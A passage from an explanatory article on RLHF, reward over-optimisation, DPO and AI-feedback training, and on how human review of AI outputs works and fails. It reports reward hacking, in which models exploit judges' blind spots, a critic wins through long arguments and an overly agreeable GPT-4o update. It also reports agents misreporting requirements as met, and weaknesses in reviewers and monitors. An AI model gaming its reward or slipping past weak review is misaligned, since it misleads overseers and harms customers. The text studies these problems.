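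Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the peak and softened the decline. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Using four times as many comparisons helped a good deal, but repeating the same ones four times did not help. Increasing the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters made little difference to where the peak fell.

In these experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, whether or not a KL penalty had slowed it down. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early. PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did, but Gao and colleagues could not say why. They warned that the result might depend on their settings. Their gold model was also more consistent than any group of labellers, since it always gave the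 same answer the same score.

#### Work since 2022

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest achievable true reward grew very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that square root by only about 40%. The pattern held when they added realistic noise that changed a third of the labels, though the fit was looser.

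Their result also suggests how far to train. The KL divergence that developers allow should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so with ten times as much data they should allow only about 2.3 more units. Allowing less wastes some of the data, and allowing more risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested this with best-of-n sampling and with the exponential formula applied to a fixed set of answers, but not yet with human labellers or reinforcement learning.

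A flawed reward does not always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks answers perfectly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. With other errors, quality may fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the answers that training moves towards.

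Collecting new judgements during training can keep a reward model from going out of date, as Christiano and colleagues found with Pong. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained small models to write short stories and plans for research experiments, tasks with no automatic test of quality. When a model of similar strength scored the answers, over-optimisation began within a few hundred steps. Ye and Benton then paused training at intervals, collected an expert's written assessments of the latest answers, and used them to update the reward model.

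With these updates, the story writer improved as much as it did when the expert scored everything, using a third as many expert assessments. The research planner did the same with a tenth as many. The "expert" was a stronger language model standing in for a person, so the savings with real experts could differ. Ye and Benton also found over-optimisation hard to reverse, so the timing of the updates mattered. Similar problems can occur in released products, as OpenAI found with an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o in 2025.

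Wang, Wu and colleagues tried to keep the reward model current without new human judgements. Their method scores the policy's latest answers, sorts them into better and worse than expected, and trains the reward model on the sorted answers. The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose only slightly, from 76.0% to 77.3%. Because the new training signal comes from the reward model's own scores, the method may not correct mistakes that the reward model makes confidently.

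### Variants of the method

People often use "RLHF" loosely for any training that follows this general pattern. The main variants each replace a different part of it.

| Method | Where the judgement comes from | What provides the training signal |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Labellers' comparisons | A reward model's scores |
| Direct preference optimisation | Usually labellers' or a model's comparisons | The comparisons themselves |
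| AI feedback | A language model | The language model's verdicts, or a reward model trained on them |
| Verifiable rewards | A known answer or a test | An automatic check |

#### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It relies on the formula for the ideal solution. If a reward determines the ideal probabilities, then the probabilities also reveal the reward. For any two answers A and B:

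r(A) − r(B) = β × [log(p(A) / p_ref(A)) − log(p(B) / p_ref(B))]

The three refund replies show that this works. The false reply's probability rose from 0.2 to 0.53, and the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is 0.97. The curt reply's probability fell from 0.5 to 0.18, which gives −1.03. These logarithms differ by 2, which is also the difference between the two replies' rewards.

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the reward model's scores. Training on a comparison then directly raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. Developers need only the model being trained and the reference model, and neither has to write new answers during training. The training signal can still come entirely from human comparisons.

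Dropping the reward model does not prevent over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also described these methods well. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

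#### AI feedback

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model replaces the human labeller as the judge. People still have some influence, because they trained the judge and write its instructions. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the model being trained inherits the judge's blind spots and learns to produce answers the judge scores highly.

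*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems and had a weaker model judge its solutions. They knew the correct answers but kept them out of the training. During training, the judge's rewards rose, while the solutions became less accurate and the judge got worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Without the correct answers, a developer would have seen only the rising rewards and would not have known when to stop.

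Kenton and colleagues then had the same model also act as a critic, which argued against each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and held up much better as training continued. The critic had to keep to a word limit. In early trials without one, it won almost every time by writing long arguments, which the judge favoured.

#### Verifiable rewards

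For some tasks, a program can check the answer. It can compare a mathematical result with the known solution or run tests on code, and reward the model only if the answer passes. Kenton and colleagues trained one version of their model this way, and it reached 77.3% accuracy, higher than either version with an AI judge.

These checks are reliable but narrow. Wang, Tian and colleagues at Fudan University note that a check on the final answer ignores the reasoning behind it, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning receives the full reward. Automatic checks also cannot measure whether a refund reply is tactful, so human preferences remain useful for judging qualities like tact.

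### Human feedback in current models

Preference training used to be the central step in turning a raw language model into an assistant, but Lambert describes how its role has changed since InstructGPT. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million examples to imitate and about a million preference pairs, then added a short round of training on verifiable rewards with roughly 10,000 prompts. Training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, instead centred on verifiable rewards at large scale and used preference reward models near the end to polish the result.

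By 2026, several developers were training separate specialist models for different skills and then teaching one final model to imitate them all. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten. Reinforcement learning has become a larger part of these recipes, but much of it involves no human comparisons. Even a stage that trains on preferences may not use human ones, since a language model can supply the preferences.

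Developers of the leading closed models disclose less. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that it works with people who help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It says the overall aim of this part of training is to match the values in Claude's constitution, which the company wrote. Anthropic therefore still has people choose between outputs, alongside other sources of guidance.

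According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), users' conversations with ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding tool, may go into training unless they opt out. Experienced professionals also created examples of real office work, and earlier OpenAI models generated synthetic data. OpenAI does not mention preference rankings in the summary, but it was filling in a form about broad categories of content, so the omission is weak evidence that it has stopped using them. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI credits the model's better alignment partly to changes in its grading during reinforcement learning, but does not make clear how much of that grading comes from people.

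These documents and NVIDIA's reports on its Nemotron models indicate that human comparisons are still used, but are now one part of a much larger process. Nobody outside the companies can say what share of the leading models' training depends on these comparisons.

### What training produces

Training changes the model's weights, so afterwards the model can answer requests without the reward model, the reference model or the labellers. Best-of-n sampling uses the same reward model but doesn't change the weights, so the reward model has to be run on every request to select one of several drafts.

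Changing the weights also affects how the model responds to requests unlike any that the labellers saw. InstructGPT's training data was more than 96% English and contained little programming, yet the model became better at answering questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. It also became worse at translating French, although no labeller had asked for that change.

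The trained refund model would also produce its false reply in use. Labellers might have compared their last drafts months earlier, and RLHF involves no further human judgement when a new message arrives. If the shop sent drafts automatically, about 53 of every 100 customers with the same cracked kettle would read that the shop makes no exceptions, in a reply no one at the shop had seen.

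## How a human review step works

A review step takes staff time for every draft it covers, and it stops only the errors that the reviewer notices.

### One draft, from queue to record

Suppose the shop holds every refusal for review, because a wrong one can cost a customer money she is owed. If the model drafts a reply approving a refund on a $15 mug, the software sends it without review. When the customer with the cracked kettle writes in, the model drafts its fluent, false reply that the shop makes no exceptions after thirty days, and the software adds the draft to the reviewer's queue.

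The reviewer opens the draft alongside the customer's message and photograph of the crack, the order and delivery dates, and the returns policy. She checks whether the draft has the facts right and applies the policy correctly, then whether it promises anything the shop can't do, and finally its tone. A draft either meets these requirements or fails them. If four drafts are all wrong, the reviewer can reject them all, even though a labeller could still rank them.

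The reviewer can approve the draft, edit it, reject it or escalate it. If she rejects it, someone starts again. If she escalates it, the case goes to a colleague with more knowledge or authority, which would make sense if the photograph suggested that the customer had dropped the kettle herself. Here the reviewer edits the draft, keeping the greeting and replacing the refusal with an approval, and the customer sees only the edited version.

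The software stores the draft, the version sent, the decision and the reason for it, along with the reviewer's name and the model version. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends also tracking how long items wait, how long reviewers spend on them, and how often reviewers escalate or overrule. With these records, the shop can answer later complaints and spot recurring mistakes.

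None of this changes the model's weights, so if the model makes the same false refusal for the next cracked kettle, a reviewer has to catch it again. Training on the stored corrections is a separate step that somebody has to decide to take.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where reviewing and updating were separate. For three months, eight tutors on a university statistics course read students' conversations with an AI learning assistant and commented on its answers. The tutors had to cover at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before students saw any changes based on it, and the team used the feedback to update the assistant only once.

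### Where review takes place

Organisations also review at other points, and what a reviewer can stop depends on what she is judging and when.

| Type of review | What the person judges | What a refusal can stop | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item check | One draft, before the shop sends it | That draft | Errors the reviewer misses, and drafts that skip review |
| Final sign-off | A finished batch or document, before release | The whole batch or document | Errors in parts the approver didn't read |
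| Quality-assurance sampling | Some finished replies, usually after the shop has sent them | Future repeats, if somebody fixes the cause | The errors in replies already sent |
| Release approval | Test results for a model version | Use of that version | Individual errors once the version is in use |

The shop would use final sign-off if it recalled a faulty kettle and had the model draft letters to 2,000 buyers. A manager could stop the entire mailing, but if she read only ten letters, she could easily miss a wrong refund amount in one of the others.

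In quality-assurance sampling, staff usually read replies that customers have already received. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that a developer can reset a test database, "but a sent message stays sent". If a shop sends a customer the wrong advice about a kettle, it can write again, apologise and pay, but the customer may already have thrown the kettle away. If staff check a sample before a mailing goes out, they can still hold it back.

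Timing matters even more for AI agents. If an agent can pay refunds, reviewing its final message is too late to stop a payment. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes two ways to place checks earlier. Developers can set checkpoints in advance, such as one before any payment, and the system can trigger a review during a run when the agent is uncertain, its behaviour looks unusual or its costs are rising. Too many requests make review worse, because people rush through them.

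### What a sample can establish

Suppose the shop picks 300 of last month's replies at random and reviewers find no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero, because a sample can miss rare errors by luck. If the true rate is p, the chance that 300 random replies contain no errors is:

(1 − p)^300

If the error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 300 outputs is 0.049, and at higher rates it is smaller still. A clean sample of that size therefore gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. By a shortcut called the rule of three, the upper limit after n random outputs without an error is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean outputs, and a single error among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

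Many replies could be wrong even after a good result. If the shop sent 10,000 replies last month, an error rate just under 1% would mean nearly 100 wrong ones, and the sample wouldn't show which customers received them.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they notice only half, a clean sample shows only that the rate of errors they can notice is below 1%, and the true rate could be nearly 2%. Reviewers who don't know about the exception for damaged goods might pass every wrong refusal, even in a bigger sample.

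A random sample can also miss rare types of request. Suppose one request in 200 concerns goods damaged on arrival but reported after thirty days, and the model gets all of these wrong. A random sample of 300 requests has a 22% chance of containing none of them. If the shop cares about such cases, it should sample them separately.

### Approving a model version

Release approval takes place before a model version drafts anything for customers. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, set out a procedure that treats the AI and its human reviewers as one system:

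1. Developers run the AI on a set of past cases and use the results to choose a rule for which outputs need review.
2. They freeze that rule and test the whole arrangement on different cases.
3. The arrangement passes only if the lower limit of its estimated success rate meets the target.

A version can fail the third step even if its success rate is above the target, because the lower confidence limit must also meet the target. If 480 of the shop's 500 test drafts follow its policy, the success rate is 96%, but the lower 95% confidence limit is about 94%. A shop that required 95% would have to refuse the version or test it on more requests. In Chatrath and colleagues' trial, a system called GLM-5.2 scored 76.2% against a target of 76% and failed because its lower limit was 72.5%.

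After a failure, developers can't adjust the rule and try again on the same cases, since they would then be fitting the rule to the test. They also have to repeat the procedure after any material change to the AI, its tools or the kind of work it does. Another round of RLHF changes the weights, so it requires a new approval. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *LAAF* that suppliers often update weights and safety features after release, so the system somebody inspected may not be the one running a week later.

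Testing every version by hand would also be slow. According to *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), human review becomes expensive and inconsistent when it covers every transcript and release candidate. The paper proposes that experts spend their time preparing difficult test cases in advance. At the refund desk, one such case could be a customer reporting a cracked kettle six weeks after purchase.

### The cost of checking everything

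If a reviewer spends three minutes on each draft, 1,000 drafts take 50 hours, and the next 1,000 take another 50. In RLHF, developers collect a set of human comparisons to train the model, and the changed weights then affect every later draft without further labelling.

A shop with 400 drafts a day would need 20 hours of review a day, or two and a half full-time staff. If the number of drafts doubled and the staff stayed the same, each draft would get 90 seconds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about software, where agents can produce more code without increasing the capacity to review it. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer and, when the queue exceeds it, slowing the system down, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers.

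### Choosing which drafts to review

Most organisations with a large volume of outputs need a routing rule, which decides which outputs a person reviews. One approach compares the cost of a review with the loss it is expected to prevent. Suppose a shop pays a reviewer $20 an hour, so a three-minute review costs $1, and an unnoticed wrong reply costs the shop $40 in lost business. Review is then worthwhile if the draft has more than a 1 in 40 chance of being wrong. This assumes the reviewer catches every error. If she catches only half, the threshold rises to 1 in 20.

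*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) uses this kind of calculation for content moderation, estimating the cost of a missed error from the customers a business would lose. The method leaves out harm that costs the business nothing, such as the price of a kettle lost by a customer who accepts a wrongful refusal and keeps shopping there.

Reid and colleagues suggest routing actions by risk and reversibility. Automatic rules can handle actions that are low-risk and easy to undo, while people review those that are high-impact, irreversible, unfamiliar or directed outside the organisation. For example, the software could categorise an incoming message automatically but would pass a refusal to a reviewer.

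*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that when review time is limited, priority should depend on whether a reviewer's intervention would help, as well as on the likelihood of error, its impact and the effort of checking. For example, if a draft is doubtful because the order record is missing, a refund reviewer can't fix that in three minutes, so the case should go directly to whoever can find the record.

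#### Routing by the model's confidence

Another option is to send a reviewer the drafts the model is least sure of. Chatrath and colleagues tested this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence percentage. Answers with confidence below a chosen cut-off would go to a clinician. No clinicians took part, and the researchers assumed that clinicians would get 90% of the cases right.

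Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify for a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. The combined reliability is a weighted average:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

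For Sonnet 5, this is roughly 0.70 × 0.84 + 0.30 × 0.90, or 0.86. The result exceeds the target partly because the researchers chose the cut-off with a safety margin. The formula also shows that reviewers' accuracy limits what routing can achieve. If reviewers get 90% of cases right and the accepted answers are less accurate than that, no cut-off can bring the total above 90%.

#### When the model is confidently wrong

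Routing by confidence misses the errors a model makes with high confidence, and there can be many of them. In the half of cases where each system was most confident, 16.3% to 25.5% of the answers were wrong. Some Gemini models reported 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases. One of them used only five confidence values, and the only cut-off that met the target sent every case to review.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, so a confidence cut-off could waste reviewers' time on easy cases while missing errors on hard ones. When the models guessed a person's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34.2%,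 but their chance of being right was 9.6%. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that legal AI tools rated their own confidence between 8.8 and 9.4 out of 10 even on the newer statutory cases, where their accuracy fell.

Developers can also measure uncertainty without asking the model about it, by generating ten answers to the same question and checking how far they agree. Chaturvedi and colleagues give the example of a clinical question where seven answers agree, two share another meaning and one differs from both, which suggests that the model is unsure. But the researchers note that this method can't detect an error the model makes consistently. After heavy optimisation against a flawed reward model, all ten drafts might tell the customer that the shop makes no exceptions. Comparing the draft with the written returns policy could expose the mistake, provided the exception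 is written there and not just known to experienced staff.

A more cautious rule catches more errors but leaves more work for people. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), routing on a language model's own output sent about 68% of would-be errors to review. Combining signals raised this to about 87% but cut the share of cases decided automatically from 51–59% to about 21%.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with developers who have a language model score its confidence in each response. Experts review the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The sample can't catch every confident error, but it lets the team estimate how common such errors are. A rule that ignores confidence, such as reviewing every refusal, would have caught the kettle draft whatever the model's confidence score.

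### Substantive review and formal sign-off

A formal sign-off shows that a named person approved something. A review is substantive if that person examined the evidence, formed her own judgement and could have refused. The shop's records can look identical in both cases. A reviewer who approves 1,000 drafts in five hours spends an average of 18 seconds on each. That might be enough for very simple replies, but not for comparing a photograph, a delivery date and a returns policy.

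Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that writers often call for human oversight without specifying who should review, what evidence reviewers should see or what authority they should have to overrule. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes how a workflow can include a human reviewer and still fail because the reviewer sees too little, arrives too late, has no practical way to check the work or has no power to stop it.

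The refund reviewer therefore needs to know the returns policy well enough to recognise when an exception applies, and she needs time to look it up when she is unsure. She also needs evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as the photograph and the original policy, so that she can reach her own conclusion. If her screen shows only the draft and the model's note that "the request is outside the thirty-day limit", both contain the same mistake and she has nothing to check them against.

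The reviewer also has to be able to refuse approval without having to justify each refusal to a manager as a delay. For AI agents, Reid and colleagues would let reviewers pause the agent's work, withdraw its access to tools and reverse actions that haven't yet taken effect. They warn that people who mostly approve automated work can gradually lose the skills to judge it, and suggest keeping some cases for people to handle from the start.

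Motivation also affects how carefully people review. The tutors in Faas and colleagues' study found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments made a difference. Changes to the review screen let them choose more interesting conversations and share examples with each other, but they remained unsure whether their work mattered. The study covered only eight tutors on one course, so it can't show how common this is. Faas and colleagues also warn that reviewers without real influence may be blamed for outcomes they couldn't have changed.

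### How common human checking is

The most detailed figures on deployed agents come from Pan and colleagues, who surveyed 306 people building AI agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They based their main findings on the 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use.

The survey's most quoted result is that 74% of respondents relied on people to check whether outputs were correct. Only 31 respondents answered that question, so the figure represents 23 people. Respondents could choose several methods, and 52% used a language model as a judge. The 74% figure covers checks during development as well as in production, so it doesn't mean that people approve every output of 74% of deployed agents.

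Another survey question, with 60 answers, is more informative about agents in use. In 68% of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% of agents took fewer than five. In the interviews, developers said people made the final decision on what an agent proposed. At one company, an agent recommended fixes for technical faults and engineers carried them out. Just over half of the surveyed agents mainly served the organisation's own employees, which makes it easier for someone to step in.

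The respondents came mostly from the researchers' professional networks and from events about AI agents, and Pan and colleagues caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates. Agents have also become much more capable since 2025, so teams may now let them run longer.

Anthropic studied the actions of agents that use its models, according to *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, a blog post from the software supplier Darwin AI. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% were irreversible. The post's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which the refund desk does several hundred times a day. Neither the survey nor the blog post gives the share of errors that the people involved caught.

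## How many errors reviewers catch

In two 2026 experiments, people who checked an AI system's work missed more than half of the errors that researchers had planted in it. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of faulty outputs she flags as faulty, and her false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs she flags as faulty. A catch rate means little on its own, because a reviewer could reach 100% by rejecting every output.

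Suppose the shop's model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 40 are wrong, and the reviewers have a catch rate of 44% and a false alarm rate of 10%:

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Correct drafts | 96 | 864 | 960 |

If the reviewers correct every error they flag, the number of wrong replies falls from 40 to 22. They also spend time on 96 correct drafts, and only about one in six of the drafts they flag contains an error.

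Nobody can fill in this table from ordinary work, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed. Researchers instead mix outputs they know to be wrong with outputs they know to be right, and count how many of each the reviewers flag. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If the shop tested its reviewers with 50 wrong drafts and they caught 22, the catch rate would be 44%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 58%.

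### Checking an AI's scores

The rates in the table come from *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026). Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told participants to verify the scores because the AI could be wrong, but didn't mention the planted errors.

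An error counted as caught if a participant marked their agreement as 1 or 2 out of 5. Participants caught bigger errors more often, with rates of 29% for two-point errors, 41% for three-point errors and 55% for four-point errors. They still missed nearly half of the four-point errors, which put the score at the opposite end of the scale. They were somewhat better at spotting undeserved praise (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

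These errors may have been easier to catch than many real ones, because the researchers dropped any that participants could not have verified from the video alone. In one biology video, for example, the narrator made a genuine mistake, placing the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI flagged it, but all 12 participants had accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored the video, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge it.

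Participants revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. Keeping their ratings was usually right in this experiment, because they had already rated the video themselves and a wrong AI score gave them no reason to change them. At the refund desk, however, a reviewer who doubts a draft but leaves it alone sends the mistake to the customer.

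### Checking an agent's work

An agent's answer can be harder to check than a score, because the mistake may lie in any of many steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and lists what it does. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

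In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated the price of a child's ticket because it couldn't find it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got to the right answer.

In the second study, participants used three kinds of summary, written by the researchers, to judge whether the agent's answers were correct. They identified wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. Participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. Several accepted a wrong answer because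 the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

The third study compared Magentic-UI's original display with a new one that linked such a checklist to the full record of the agent's actions. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48. Finding an error took them an average of 230 seconds instead of 271, though with so few participants this difference could be due to chance. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside each requirement contributed to the higher confidence, because a tick appeared whenever the agent had recorded a requirement as met, even if it wasn't.

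*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined more closely when checking fails. The researchers asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two, it wrote faulty code that failed the automatic tests, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the other two, it wrote faulty code that passed the tests, which the researchers called a silent defect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

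Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result, or 39%. They recognised another four but failed to fix them, which makes the catch rate 45%. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the required tests, but in 23 of those the checks were generic, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of these they didn't realise what it meant.

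One task was to write a program that totals a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Rereading the kettle reply for tone and grammar would not show that it contradicts the returns policy.

Participants seldom seemed to realize they had missed something. In 79% of the cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

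### Automation bias

People show automation bias when they accept a system's suggestion because the system made it, despite evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. Unlike a lapse of attention, it can lead people to give up a correct judgement they would have reached alone.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious the image looked. The radiologists believed the ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had supplied them. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

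| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave some protection, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion misled them.

Some of this may be deference to advice in general. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. If reviewers do defer to advice in general, telling them to distrust machines would not remove the problem, and a second person's wrong opinion could mislead them too.

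Language models have a similar effect on doctors, even those who have learned about the danger. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

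Physicians given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Using the recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group used them. Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the result doesn't show whether it helped, only that it wasn't enough to prevent the gap.

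### When AI and people do better together

AI advice can correct people as well as mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each. After each answer, they saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned only 23 right ones.

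When physicians were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases, or 65%. They did so in 23 of 25 cases when none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so those who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. Still, a genuine source can easily make a wrong conclusion more convincing. For example, the draft refusing the kettle refund could quote the thirty-day rule word for word, and the refusal would still be wrong.

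Pathologists, who examine tissue samples, did better still in a randomised trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Their diagnoses became more accurate with AI assistance, and they changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one in only 0.6% of observations. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a less favourable result. Experts estimated whether the percentage of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, first on their own and then after seeing the AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times.

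The 38 harmful switches are about 7% of assessments. Both the 7% and the 0.6% are calculated from totals that include cases where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so neither is the share of bad advice that people accepted. A very accurate AI would produce a low percentage even if people followed it blindly.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known meta-analysis of such experiments, and *AutoAnalysis* (2026) extends it. Both report differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. In *AutoAnalysis*, people working with AI did better than people working alone by an average of 0.53 across 1,955 results. But in the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The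 2024 figures, which came mostly from older kinds of AI, were 0.64 and 0.23.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that, in the 2024 analysis, people and AI working together usually did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, and usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Working together also tended to hurt performance on decisions and improve it on creating content. Editing a refund reply involves both deciding and writing, and results varied widely between experiments, so these averages can't predict how the shop's reviewers would do.

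Reviewers can make an accurate system worse. Of the 1,000 refund drafts, they correct 18 wrong ones and question 96 correct ones. If they look again and send the correct drafts unchanged, the review only takes extra time. But if they change more than 18 of the correct drafts into wrong replies, customers get more wrong replies than they would have without review. A more accurate model leaves reviewers fewer errors to fix and more correct drafts that they could make wrong.

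### Vigilance and skill

A reviewer who sees one correct draft after another has less and less reason to expect an error. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users of AI agents have to approve so many requests that they stop paying attention.

Attention may fade quickly. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one task with correct code in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

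The loss of skill that Reid and colleagues warn about is an older concern. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, and so are less prepared when it fails. At the refund desk, a new employee who has only approved drafts may never learn when the exception for damaged goods applies.

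Colonoscopy is one of the few fields where researchers have measured how well people work without AI before and after a period of using it. The software highlights possible growths in the bowel for doctors to check. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in examinations they carried out without the software.

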